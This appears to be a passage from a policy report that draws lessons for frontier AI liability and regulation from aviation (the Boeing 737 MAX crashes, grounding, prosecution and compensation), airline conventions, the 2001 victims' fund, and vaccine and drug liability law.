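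In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for AI in several kinds of liability policy. Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the American market, announced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November 2026 exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most customers had not checked whether they were still covered. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), the consultant Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. By contrast, some British insurers now cover AI explicitly, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

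Specialist cover exists but is small. Armilla began selling a policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses caused by faulty AI tools, and Testudo and Trout's employer are in the same business. Their customers are mainly businesses that use or sell AI products. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI, a frontier developer, had bought up to $300 million of cover for AI risks by October 2025, though one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. Even the higher figure is less than the $500 million required for one reactor site.

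Trout and colleagues, who include employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, think businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers shared data and agreed on standards. For the worst cases, they suggest a mutual insurer for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds and a government backstop. They warn against waiting until after a disaster to set these up. Terrorism insurance largely disappeared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which held up construction and grounded aircraft. They estimate that if insurers withdrew in the same way after an AI catastrophe, $100 billion of direct damage could lead to several trillion dollars of lost output.

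## Aviation: the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the airline compensation rules

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, automated software that Boeing had kept out of the pilots' training forced the nose down. Aircraft makers have no shared compensation fund like the one for American reactors, and victims' families sued under ordinary tort law. Federal prosecutors charged Boeing with fraud, and regulators around the world grounded every 737 MAX.

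### The software and what Boeing told the regulator

For the MAX, Boeing updated a 1960s design with larger engines, which it had to mount higher and further forward. This tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that adjusted the tail to bring the nose down without a command from the pilots.

MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle at which the wing met the air. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down. If the pilots corrected this, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later. This cycle repeated on both flights until the pilots could not recover (Yamat, 2026, *Jury awards $49.5 million to family of 24-year-old who died*). Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302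 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide how much extra training pilots of older 737s would need to fly the MAX. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres and later extended it to low speeds. According to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Boeing, two of the company's technical pilots deceived the FAA group that set the training. Other Boeing employees had disclosed the change to different FAA staff, who were judging whether the aircraft was airworthy.

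In January 2017 a Boeing employee emailed the training group about its draft report: "Delete MCAS, recall we decided we weren't going to cover it." The group left MCAS out and did not require training in a full flight simulator. Boeing had estimated that such training would cost it $243.6 million. The Department of Justice later cited the email in its criminal charge.

### The grounding

After the first crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond if the system misfired and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. An internal FAA analysis from December 2018, which a House committee released a year later, estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over roughly 45 years, or one every three years. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

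A federal statute lets the Administrator of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issue orders that take effect immediately if the Administrator finds that "an emergency exists related to safety in air commerce". The statute sets no minimum probability or size of harm and requires no hearing beforehand. The FAA used this power on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), barred American airlines from flying the MAX anywhere and barred everyone from flying it in the United States. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights, and the FAA could permit test flights and empty flights to storage. An airline that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate. The order had no expiry date, but anyone with a substantial interest in it had 60 days to ask a federal appeals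 court to review it.

By then the European regulator and at least 42 other countries had acted, according to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*, and Boeing itself was recommending a suspension. The order reversed the position of the FAA, which had been vouching for the aircraft, as Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) noted. President Trump announced the order, according to Reints's *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes* (2019).

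The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it changed its position because of new evidence. That day, investigators learned from the wreckage how the aircraft had been configured just after takeoff, and analysts refined the satellite data on its flight path. Both the configuration and the flight path resembled those in the Lion Air crash. The FAA concluded that the similarities justified investigating "the possibility of a shared cause", but it did not find that MCAS had caused either accident. In testimony to Congress two months later, *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), the FAA described its approach as "data-driven".

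Other regulators had grounded the MAX on less evidence, mainly because two new MAXs had crashed soon after takeoff within five months. No MAX crashed in the days the FAA waited, so nobody died because of the delay, but the FAA could not have known that in advance. An agency that has certified a product also has some incentive to doubt evidence that it made a mistake, and regulators abroad had less at stake.

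The Federal Aviation Administration's *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2020) lifted the ban on 18 November 2020, 20 months after it was imposed. Before flying the plane again, airlines had to install software that compares two sensors and does not keep pushing the nose down. Pilots had to train in a simulator, the expense Boeing had avoided in 2017. In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion, far more than it has paid in criminal fines. For a company this size, the prospect of a grounding may deter carelessness more than the prospect of prosecution does.

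### The criminal case

Federal prosecutors charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States by obstructing the FAA's work, but not with causing the deaths. The conduct of two technical pilots was enough to make the company guilty under respondeat superior, but it would not have been enough under the traditional English identification rule, because neither pilot was close to board level.

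The Department of Justice filed the charge on 7 January 2021 together with a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the department would drop the case after three years if Boeing kept its promises. Boeing admitted the facts but did not keep its promises, and a second agreement followed in 2025.

| | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million more |
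| Compensation to airlines | $1.77 billion | none |
| Compensation to victims' families | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| Spending on compliance, quality and safety | no set amount | $455 million |
| Total | $2.51 billion | $1.14 billion |

About 70 per cent of the 2021 total was compensation to Boeing's own customers for the grounding, and Boeing could count what it had already paid them towards that amount. The fine matched the cost of the simulator training Boeing had avoided. Sentencing guidelines allowed up to twice as much, but prosecutors chose the bottom of the range. A fine equal to the gain is a weak deterrent, because a company with any chance of escaping detection still expects to profit.

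Prosecutors did not ask for an outside monitor in their 2021 agreement with Boeing, on the grounds that the misconduct was not widespread and senior managers had not facilitated it. In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to end, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. That May, the Department of Justice found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud, according to the Department's chronology, *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

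Boeing then agreed to plead guilty and accept probation and a monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor. In May 2025, under a new administration, the Department of Justice accepted weaker terms. Under its *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), the Department promised to drop the charge, and Boeing promised to pay the sums in the table and hire a compliance consultant that it chose itself for two years. The agreement brought the total fine to the legal maximum of $487.2 million.

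O'Connor thought the dismissal was a mistake, but he granted it in November 2025 because precedent let him refuse only if prosecutors had acted in bad faith or given no real reasons. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", since Boeing had signed a confession to every element of the crime.

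Some of the families appealed under the Crime Victims' Rights Act, which entitles victims to confer with prosecutors. O'Connor had ruled in 2022 that the families counted as crime victims, and later that the Department had broken the Act by negotiating the 2021 agreement without them. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement. It also found that prosecutors had consulted the families properly in 2025, and that the Act gave the court no power to review the dismissal itself. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, objected in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had rejected the families' challenge in 2023 as premature. Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 families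 supported the deal, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*. The court refused a rehearing in May 2026. Prosecutors can still revive the charge if Boeing breaches the new agreement.

The only person to stand trial was Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the MAX. The Deccan Herald's *Boeing reaches $2.5 billion settlement with US over 737 Max* reported before his trial that his lawyers had denied he misled anyone. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud after deliberating for less than two hours. His main defence was that Boeing had made him a scapegoat for the failures of its corporate culture. Prosecutors had told the court a year earlier that the misconduct was not widespread, so their account put most of the blame on Forkner and a second pilot, whom they never charged.

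No Boeing executive faced charges. The TEPCO executives were tried for negligence, though the courts acquitted them, but fraud requires an intent to deceive. The responsible corporate officer doctrine, which lets courts convict an executive without proof of intent, does not apply to defrauding the FAA.

### What the families recovered

Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash, so juries in those cases decided only how much it should pay. The families did not have to prove a defect, and Boeing avoided a public trial of its conduct. The company settled most of the claims from both crashes on confidential terms, including one in January 2026 just after the lawyers had picked a jury, according to ch-aviation.

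Three cases had reached a verdict by August 2026, all in Chicago:

- In November 2025 a jury awarded $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant. Interest and other sums brought this to $35.8 million, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Jury awards $28M to family of a United Nations consultant* (2025).
- In May 2026 another awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, who was 24. Of this, $21 million was for what she suffered on the flight, $16.5 million for the loss of her companionship and $12 million for grief.
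- In August 2026 a third awarded $29 million to the family of Michael Ryan, a United Nations engineer, as CTV News' *US jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* reports. His family's lawyers, Podhurst Orseck, put the total at $38 million with interest.

The Stumo family also wanted punitive damages from Boeing executives and suppliers. The court dismissed those claims, and the family's lawyers plan to appeal, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million to family of 737 MAX* (2026). Boeing's insurance cover for the Ethiopian crash is also in dispute, and Law360's *Boeing Wants Ex-Judge To Be Umpire In Crash Coverage Row* describes the arbitration.

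The three awards average about $36 million before interest. If the families of all 346 victims had each received that much, Boeing would have owed about $12 billion. The real total is probably much lower, because most families settled and courts in many countries award less for a death. Boeing could have survived paying even $12 billion. At the same rate, an AI accident that killed 10,000 people would produce about $360 billion in claims, which few companies could pay.

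### The Montreal Convention

Passengers' families can also claim against the airline. The Montreal Convention of 1999 governs these claims for international flights. It replaced the Warsaw Convention of 1929, which protected a young industry by capping an airline's liability at about $8,300 per passenger unless the airline committed wilful misconduct. Governments raised that cap several times and then abandoned it, which suggests that a cap meant for an industry's early years need not be permanent.

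The Montreal Convention has two tiers of liability. It states its limits in special drawing rights (SDR), a unit that the International Monetary Fund bases on five major currencies.

1. Up to 151,880 SDR per passenger, or roughly $200,000, the airline is strictly liable for a death or bodily injury that an accident on board causes. It can reduce the payment only if the passenger was partly at fault.
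2. Above that amount there is no cap, but the airline escapes liability if it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame.

A family with $3 million in losses therefore gets the first $200,000 regardless of fault, and the other $2.8 million unless the airline proves it was not at fault. The current first-tier limit has applied since December 2024. When the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, the limit was 113,100 SDR (about $157,000 at the time). The Lion Air flight flew between two Indonesian cities, so the convention generally did not cover it.

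A rule like the second tier would help people who sue AI developers, because developers hold most of the evidence. A developer that had to prove it had been careful could win only by disclosing its tests and decisions, which would give it a reason to test thoroughly and keep good records.

The convention also bans punitive damages, and it covers only passengers, baggage and cargo. People on the ground must rely on national law. Many victims of an AI catastrophe would likewise have no contract with the developer. Families still litigate the meaning of "accident", even though the US Supreme Court defined it in 1985 as an unexpected or unusual event external to the passenger. The Court recently declined to clarify the definition in the case of a 14-year-old who died of cardiac arrest on a flight, according to Law360's *Justices Skip American Airlines Teen In-Flight Death Suit*.

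### The airline rescue of 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 threatened American Airlines and United Airlines, whose planes were hijacked, with more claims than they could pay. Congress passed the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act within eleven days. The Act limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to the insurance they already held, and sent all the lawsuits to one federal court in New York. It also gave the industry $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. A second law that November extended the limit to others, including aircraft makers.

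In exchange, victims could claim from a new federal fund without proving fault, but only if they gave up the right to sue the airlines. A special master, the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, calculated each award from the victim's lost earnings plus set amounts for suffering, then subtracted life insurance and similar payments. By 2004 the fund had paid about $7 billion to the families of 2,880 people who died and to 2,680 injured people. The average award for a death was about $2.1 million. About 97 per cent of the eligible families chose the fund.

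A few sued the airlines instead. The airlines argued that they owed no duty to people on the ground and could not have foreseen that hijackers would use aircraft as weapons. In 2003 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the claims, finding that a crash was a foreseeable result of a hijacking. The last wrongful-death lawsuit settled in 2011, ten years after the attacks. If a criminal used an AI system to harm people and the victims sued its developer, the court would also have to decide whether the harm was foreseeable.

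The fund paid faster than the courts, and more fairly than if victims had raced to collect limited insurance money. But taxpayers financed it, and the airlines contributed nothing in return for their protection. Under the Price-Anderson Act, by contrast, reactor owners agree in advance to pay for one another's accidents. If frontier developers expect a rescue like the airlines', they have less reason to buy insurance or take costly precautions now.

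### What carries over to AI

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work, because it cannot match their numbers or knowledge of the design. Frontier AI developers likewise run many of the safety tests on their own models. The MAX case shows that such a system can fail even when the agency receives the information, if it goes to the wrong office. In December 2020 Congress responded by requiring manufacturers to disclose any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. A similar duty for AI developers would give prosecutors a clear offence to charge if a company lied. Boeing committed a crime only because an agency had the job of evaluating MCAS, and an AI developer with no duty to report a danger to anyone commits no such crime by staying silent.

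Aircraft certification also depends on detailed standards, and there are no agreed standards that an AI model must meet to pass. Developers may release a new model before a regulator has finished examining the previous one.

Accident investigation may be the most useful aviation practice to borrow for AI. Under an international agreement, air accident investigators look for causes to prevent future crashes, not to assign blame. American law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions from lawsuits for damages, although plaintiffs can use the underlying facts. Companies and pilots therefore have less to lose by cooperating. Ethiopia's investigators published a preliminary report within four weeks of the crash, while one family waited more than seven years for a jury's verdict. An AI investigator would need logs that developers must keep and hand over, similar to a flight recorder.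 If an attacker ran a stolen model on private computers, there might be no logs.

Grounding aircraft is only a partial model for stopping an AI system. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers faster than airlines can land a fleet, but no one can recall copies that others have downloaded. In March 2019, fewer than 400 MAX aircraft were in service, and regulators knew where each one was. They also had two crashes to compare, and each crash could kill only the people aboard and those beneath it. The FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash while it worked on a fix. An AI regulator that waited for a second accident to confirm the cause could allow a much larger loss.

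## Vaccines and medicines: liability shields, compensation funds and criminal liability of executives

In 1976, 1986 and 2005, Congress passed laws protecting vaccine makers from lawsuits, each time because it feared companies would otherwise stop supplying vaccines. Laws that bar or limit suits against a class of defendants are called liability shields. Makers of ordinary medicines have much less protection. Patients can sue them over a warning label the government approved, and courts can convict their executives without proof that the executives knew of an offence.

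### The swine flu programme of 1976

In February 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a flu virus similar to the one that killed about half a million Americans in 1918. The federal government decided to vaccinate the whole population before the next winter. Until then, flu vaccine had caused its makers little legal trouble. Between 1970 and 1975 they distributed more than 70 million doses and received fewer than 20 claims, and the largest settlement was $26,000, according to *The Swine Flu Program*, a report by the government's chief auditor (Staats 1977).

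Recent court decisions on polio vaccine worried the companies more. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a girl developed polio after a Texas public clinic gave her Wyeth's oral vaccine. Wyeth had included a warning with the vaccine it shipped to the state health department, but a federal appeals court held that the company should have made sure the warning reached her parents. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) suggests that a sceptic could read this case and a later one as making the manufacturer pay for all the damage a vaccine causes.

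Insurers also feared groundless claims, since in a programme this large many people would fall ill by coincidence soon after their injection. One insurance official estimated that defending such claims could cost $9.5 billion to $25 billion even if none succeeded. The insurers excluded swine flu vaccine from the manufacturers' policies, and the manufacturers threatened to stop production and withhold the doses they had already made.

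Congress yielded in August 1976 and passed the National Swine Flu Immunization Program Act, which required anyone hurt by the vaccine to claim against the federal government, with no jury and no punitive damages. The government could recover its costs from a negligent manufacturer, so the companies still had a reason to make the vaccine carefully. The companies bought $220 million of insurance against such claims, and the government paid the $8.65 million premium as a cost of production.

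The dispute was the main reason the first deliveries slipped from July to October. It also hurt public confidence. Sencer and Millar, two insiders, recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that people took the manufacturers' demand as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine.

The pandemic never came. About 45 million people received the vaccine within ten weeks, and federal monitors noticed more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The rate was about one in 100,000 people vaccinated, according to *Balancing Consumer and Industry Interests in Public Health* (Rutkow, Maggy and colleagues, 2007). On 16 December, officials and outside experts agreed unanimously on a conference call to suspend the vaccinations (*Varga v. United States*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, 1983).

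By December 1978 people had filed more than 3,000 claims for a total of $3.16 billion, and the government had paid 11 of them, for $36,600, according to GAO's *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program*. People later brought the total to almost 4,000 claims and 1,000 lawsuits, according to GAO's *Processing of Claims Resulting From the Swine Flu Program*. The government agreed that people with Guillain-Barré syndrome had to prove only that the vaccine had caused their illness, not that anyone was at fault. It eventually paid roughly $90 million. That is less than 1 per cent of the insurance official's lower estimate for legal defence alone, but fewer than a quarter of Americans had been vaccinated.

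The Act also gave the government the job of warning people, and the government did it badly. In July 1976 its advisory committee had listed neurological disorders among the possible reactions, but the consent form people signed that autumn did not mention them. Staats urged Congress to settle who would be liable before the next mass vaccination, so that the question would not hold up another programme.

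### The 1986 Act

In the early 1980s parents sued over injuries they blamed on the combined vaccine against diphtheria, pertussis (whooping cough) and tetanus. Some manufacturers left the market and the others raised their prices, according to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a briefing by a health policy research organisation. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which set up a permanent compensation programme. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) describes how it works:

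1. A tax of $0.75 on each dose goes into a trust fund. A combined vaccine pays the tax once for each disease it prevents.
2. An injured person files a petition against the health secretary, not the manufacturer. A special master, an official who acts much like a judge, decides it. Nobody can sue a manufacturer for more than $1,000 without going through this process first.
3. The petitioner does not have to prove fault. The Vaccine Injury Table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear, such as anaphylactic shock within four hours of a measles, mumps and rubella injection. If the case matches the table, the law presumes that the vaccine was the cause. Otherwise the petitioner must prove that it probably was.
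4. The award covers medical care, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The payment for a death is $250,000. There are no punitive damages, but the fund usually pays the petitioner's lawyer, even if the petition fails.
5. The petitioner can accept the decision and give up the right to sue, or reject it and go to court. Anyone who has waited 240 days without a decision can also leave and sue.

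By August 2026 special masters and judges had decided 26,670 petitions and found almost exactly half of them compensable. The fund had paid about $5.6 billion, including lawyers' fees, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which helps run the programme. About 60 per cent of the awards came from settlements in which the government did not accept that the vaccine had caused the injury. The success rate has risen, and *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) puts it at about 85 per cent for the 17 months to November 2025.

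A typical petition still takes two to three years, partly because the law allows only eight special masters and Congress has not raised that number as the number of petitions has grown. Congress has also never raised the $250,000 limits for inflation. But the trust fund has enough money, with a balance of $4.66 billion in September 2025.

Much depends on the health secretary, who can change the table. The secretary added shoulder injuries in 2017, and petitions rose. In January 2021 the department issued a rule to remove shoulder injuries, but later withdrew it. The current secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wants to add conditions such as autism, although there is no credible evidence that vaccines cause it. KFF reports concerns that adding such a common condition could bankrupt the fund. The secretary must consult an expert commission and the public before changing the table, and opponents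 can challenge a change in court.

### Bruesewitz v. Wyeth

The 1986 Act bars suits over a vaccine's side effects if the vaccine carried proper warnings and the side effects were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared". For 25 years it was unclear whether a family could argue that a side effect was avoidable because the company could have designed a safer vaccine.

Hannah Bruesewitz was six months old in 1992 when she had her first seizures, within a day of a dose of Wyeth's combined vaccine. Her parents filed a petition for compensation in 1995, a month after the government had removed her condition from the vaccine injury table. They lost, rejected the decision and sued Wyeth over the vaccine's design. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled against them 6–2. Justice Scalia reasoned that a different design could always avoid some side effect, so the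 word "unavoidable" in the statute would bar no claims if families could sue over design. Families can still sue over a contaminated batch or an inadequate warning to doctors, and a company that withholds safety information from the government loses some of its protection.

Justice Sotomayor objected that nobody was left to make manufacturers improve an old design. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses vaccines, checks whether a vaccine is safe and effective, not whether a better one is possible. The history of the pertussis vaccine gives her objection mixed support. American doctors switched to a version with fewer side effects in the 1990s, after the Act had passed. But it was still unclear then how far the shield reached, and government advisers were recommending the newer vaccine.

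### Emergency immunity under the PREP Act

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 goes further. If the health secretary declares that a disease or other threat is, or could become, a public health emergency, companies are immune from suits over the vaccines, drugs and devices that the declaration covers. The Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* explains that the immunity extends to nearly everyone who handles the product and to claims about its design, testing, labelling, sale or use. The declaration is an unusual emergency order because it suspends victims' right to sue instead of a company's activities. It takes effect without a hearing, and the Act bars courts from reviewing it.

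The only exception to this immunity is for death or serious injury caused by "willful misconduct". The plaintiff must show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, knew there was no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh the benefit. Recklessness is not enough. If the FDA regulates the conduct, a manufacturer is immune even from these claims unless the government has taken enforcement action over that conduct.

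The secretary issued the declaration for COVID-19 on 10 March 2020 (Congressional Research Service, *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 2*), and it now runs to the end of 2029. People injured by a COVID-19 vaccine must therefore use the PREP Act's compensation programme, which differs from the 1986 programme in almost every respect. The figures for COVID-19 claims come from HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

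| | 1986 Act programme | PREP Act programme |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | tax on each dose | whatever Congress votes |
| Who decides | special masters, with appeal to the courts | health department staff, with no appeal to the courts |
| Time limit for an injury | three years from the first symptom | one year from the vaccination |
| Proof needed for an unlisted injury | more likely than not | "compelling, reliable, valid" medical and scientific evidence |
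| Lawyers' fees | usually paid | never paid |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 7,407 (COVID-19 only) |
| Claims found eligible | 13,310 (50%) | 109 (1.5%) |

By June 2026 the PREP Act programme had paid 60 of the 14,152 people who had filed COVID-19 claims, and 6,745 were still waiting for a decision. The strict standard of proof partly explains why so few were paid, but about three-quarters of the denials were because the claimant had missed the deadline or had not sent medical records, problems a lawyer could have helped with. Congress had also designed the programme for small emergencies. According to GAO, it received 491 claims in its first decade and 13,333 in response to the pandemic. Most of the programme's payments, including those for earlier emergencies, have been below $10,000.

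It is hard to tell whether legal immunity made the COVID-19 vaccines available sooner, because the government also promised to buy hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew if they would work. The 1976 episode is clearer evidence that a liability shield can secure supply, since manufacturers were already withholding vaccine and released it once the law passed.

### When a shield would make sense for AI

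The case for shielding vaccine manufacturers from liability is unusual because a vaccinated person also protects others by not infecting them, and the manufacturer cannot charge those others for the benefit. If it must still pay for every injury, it may stop making a product whose benefits far exceed its harms.

Some American bills would shield AI developers too, but there is little sign that developers need a shield to keep supplying models. Frontier developers have raced to release them while facing ordinary tort liability. A shield is easier to justify in particular emergencies. Suppose a government asks a developer to release an unfinished model within days, at a low price, to hospitals during a pandemic or to companies whose computers are under attack. The developer would take on a large risk mostly for other people's benefit and could reasonably refuse. The 1976 Act would be a good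 template for such cases, because victims could sue the government, which could then recover the money from the developer if it had been careless.

A liability shield harms safety least when something else makes companies careful. The FDA examines every vaccine before it goes on sale, and in 1976 it also tested every lot of the swine flu vaccine. No American agency examines AI models as thoroughly. An AI developer with PREP Act immunity would owe no damages even if it had recklessly skipped its own tests, and its reputation might be the main reason left for it to be careful.

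A fund like the 1986 one would also work poorly for a catastrophe, and would suit frequent, moderate injuries better. Vaccine injuries are rare, scattered and fairly predictable, at around two successful petitions per million doses, so a small tax covers them. The whole trust fund would pay the fixed $250,000 death award for about 18,600 people. One AI accident could kill more than that, and the award is far less than the $28 million to $50 million that juries awarded to the Boeing families. An injury table would also be hard to write, because nobody yet knows which harms AI systems cause or how soon they appear.

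Vaccine recipients at least choose the injection and benefit from it, but someone killed by a stranger's misuse of an AI model may never have used one. That makes it harder to justify taking away the family's right to sue.

### Should government approval protect a developer?

A company that has satisfied a regulator often argues that a jury should not be able to find it careless for doing what the regulator allowed. In American law, the company usually argues preemption, meaning that federal law overrides state law.

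Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, went to a clinic in 2000 with a migraine and nausea. A physician assistant injected the nausea drug Phenergan by a method called IV push, and the drug entered an artery. She developed gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The FDA-approved label warned of this danger but did not tell doctors to avoid IV push. A jury found the warning inadequate and awarded her $7.4 million.

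In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the verdict by six votes to three. FDA rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen a warning immediately and seek approval afterwards, so it could have obeyed both federal and Vermont law. The Court also noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, while manufacturers knew more about their own products. A drug company can still avoid liability if the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning. Under *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA refused to allow it.

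The Court had treated some medical devices differently a year earlier. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that the FDA's full approval of a heart catheter barred most suits over its design and labelling, because the device statute expressly overrides state requirements. Congress can therefore choose to make approval a defence. That choice is easier to justify when the review is demanding, and the FDA spends about 1,200 hours on an application of this kind.

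*Levine* is the better guide for AI. An AI regulator would depend on developers for most of its information, as the FDA depends on drug companies, and developers can change a model's safeguards far more quickly than a drug company can change a label. Testing before approval is also unlikely to reveal rare dangers. If the swine flu vaccine caused Guillain-Barré syndrome in one person in 100,000, a trial of 5,000 people would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of including a case. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations could likewise go undetected in a developer's tests and then happen many times a day after release.

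Giving regulatory approval no weight would be unfair to a developer that disclosed everything and followed the regulator's instructions. The *Albrecht* test deals with this reasonably well. Applied to AI, it would protect a developer that reported a danger and proposed a safeguard that the regulator then forbade, but not one that did not report the danger.

### Convicting executives without proof of intent

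The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes it a crime to ship contaminated or mislabelled food or drugs across state lines, even if the violation is accidental. The responsible corporate officer doctrine extends criminal liability to executives who had the authority to prevent the violation.

The doctrine began with the case of Joseph Dotterweich, who ran Buffalo Pharmacal, a company that repackaged other firms' drugs and shipped some that were mislabelled or below strength. Nobody showed that he had taken part in the shipments or known of the defects. The jury still convicted him, but could not agree on a verdict for the company. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter acknowledged that the law could be hard on a blameless person, but preferred to put the risk on people who could learn about the danger,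 because customers could not protect themselves.

*United States v. Park* (1975) applied this to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. FDA inspectors found evidence of rats in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and the agency wrote to him. He asked subordinates to deal with it, but inspectors found more evidence the following March. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. Park already knew that his staff had failed to fix a similar problem in Philadelphia, so he had reason to doubt their assurances. An executive can defend himself by showing that he was "powerless" to prevent a violation.

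Park's fine was $250. A first offence now carries up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $100,000, or $250,000 if someone dies. A repeat offence, or one committed with intent to defraud or mislead, carries up to three years in prison.

Prosecutors seldom use the responsible corporate officer doctrine. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty as responsible officers over the misleading marketing of the opioid OxyContin. They paid $34.5 million between them and avoided prison. Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company behind a 2010 salmonella outbreak that made at least 1,900 people ill, were each sentenced to three months in prison. A federal appeals court upheld those sentences in 2016 by two votes to one. One judge in the majority voted to uphold them because he thought the DeCosters had been negligent.

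The best argument for applying the doctrine to AI is that executives could not escape liability by being unaware of a danger. In a large company, the engineer who sees a danger may not be able to stop a release, and the executive who could stop it may never hear about it. The TEPCO executives, for example, won acquittals by arguing that they could not have foreseen the tsunami. Executives who could go to prison whether or not they knew would have good reason to ask staff about dangers. They also cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders or insurers, and the threat of prison deters them even if the company could never pay for the harm.

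The main objection is that people should be punished only when they are to blame. A developer's chief executive might follow the best advice available and still release a model that causes a disaster nobody knew how to prevent. The "powerless" defence may not help, because a chief executive can nearly always decide not to release a model. Courts have tolerated convictions without fault partly because the penalties were light. A year in prison would look trivial after mass deaths, but a much longer sentence would be hard to justify for someone who had done nothing careless. The doctrine could also punish the wrong person. A head of safety could be liable because they have authority to correct problems, while investors who pressed for an early release might escape liability. This could discourage careful people from taking the safety job.

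The doctrine also needs an underlying offence, and American law has no general offence of releasing a dangerous model. Food law, by contrast, defines contamination, and an inspector can find rat droppings. Legislators would first have to write duties for AI companies, such as keeping model weights secure, running specified tests or reporting serious incidents. An executive can check whether the company has met duties like these, so criminal liability without intent is much easier to defend for them than for a duty to prevent catastrophe.

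### Suspending a drug as an imminent hazard

The FDA normally has to offer the manufacturer a hearing before withdrawing its approval of a drug. If the drug poses an "imminent hazard to the public health", however, the health secretary can suspend the approval immediately and hold an expedited hearing afterwards. The secretary cannot delegate this decision, even to the FDA.

The leading example is phenformin, a diabetes pill that several hundred thousand Americans were taking in the 1970s. It sometimes caused lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. Estimates ranged from dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. FDA advisers recommended taking it off the market in late 1976, and a consumer group petitioned for an emergency suspension in April 1977.

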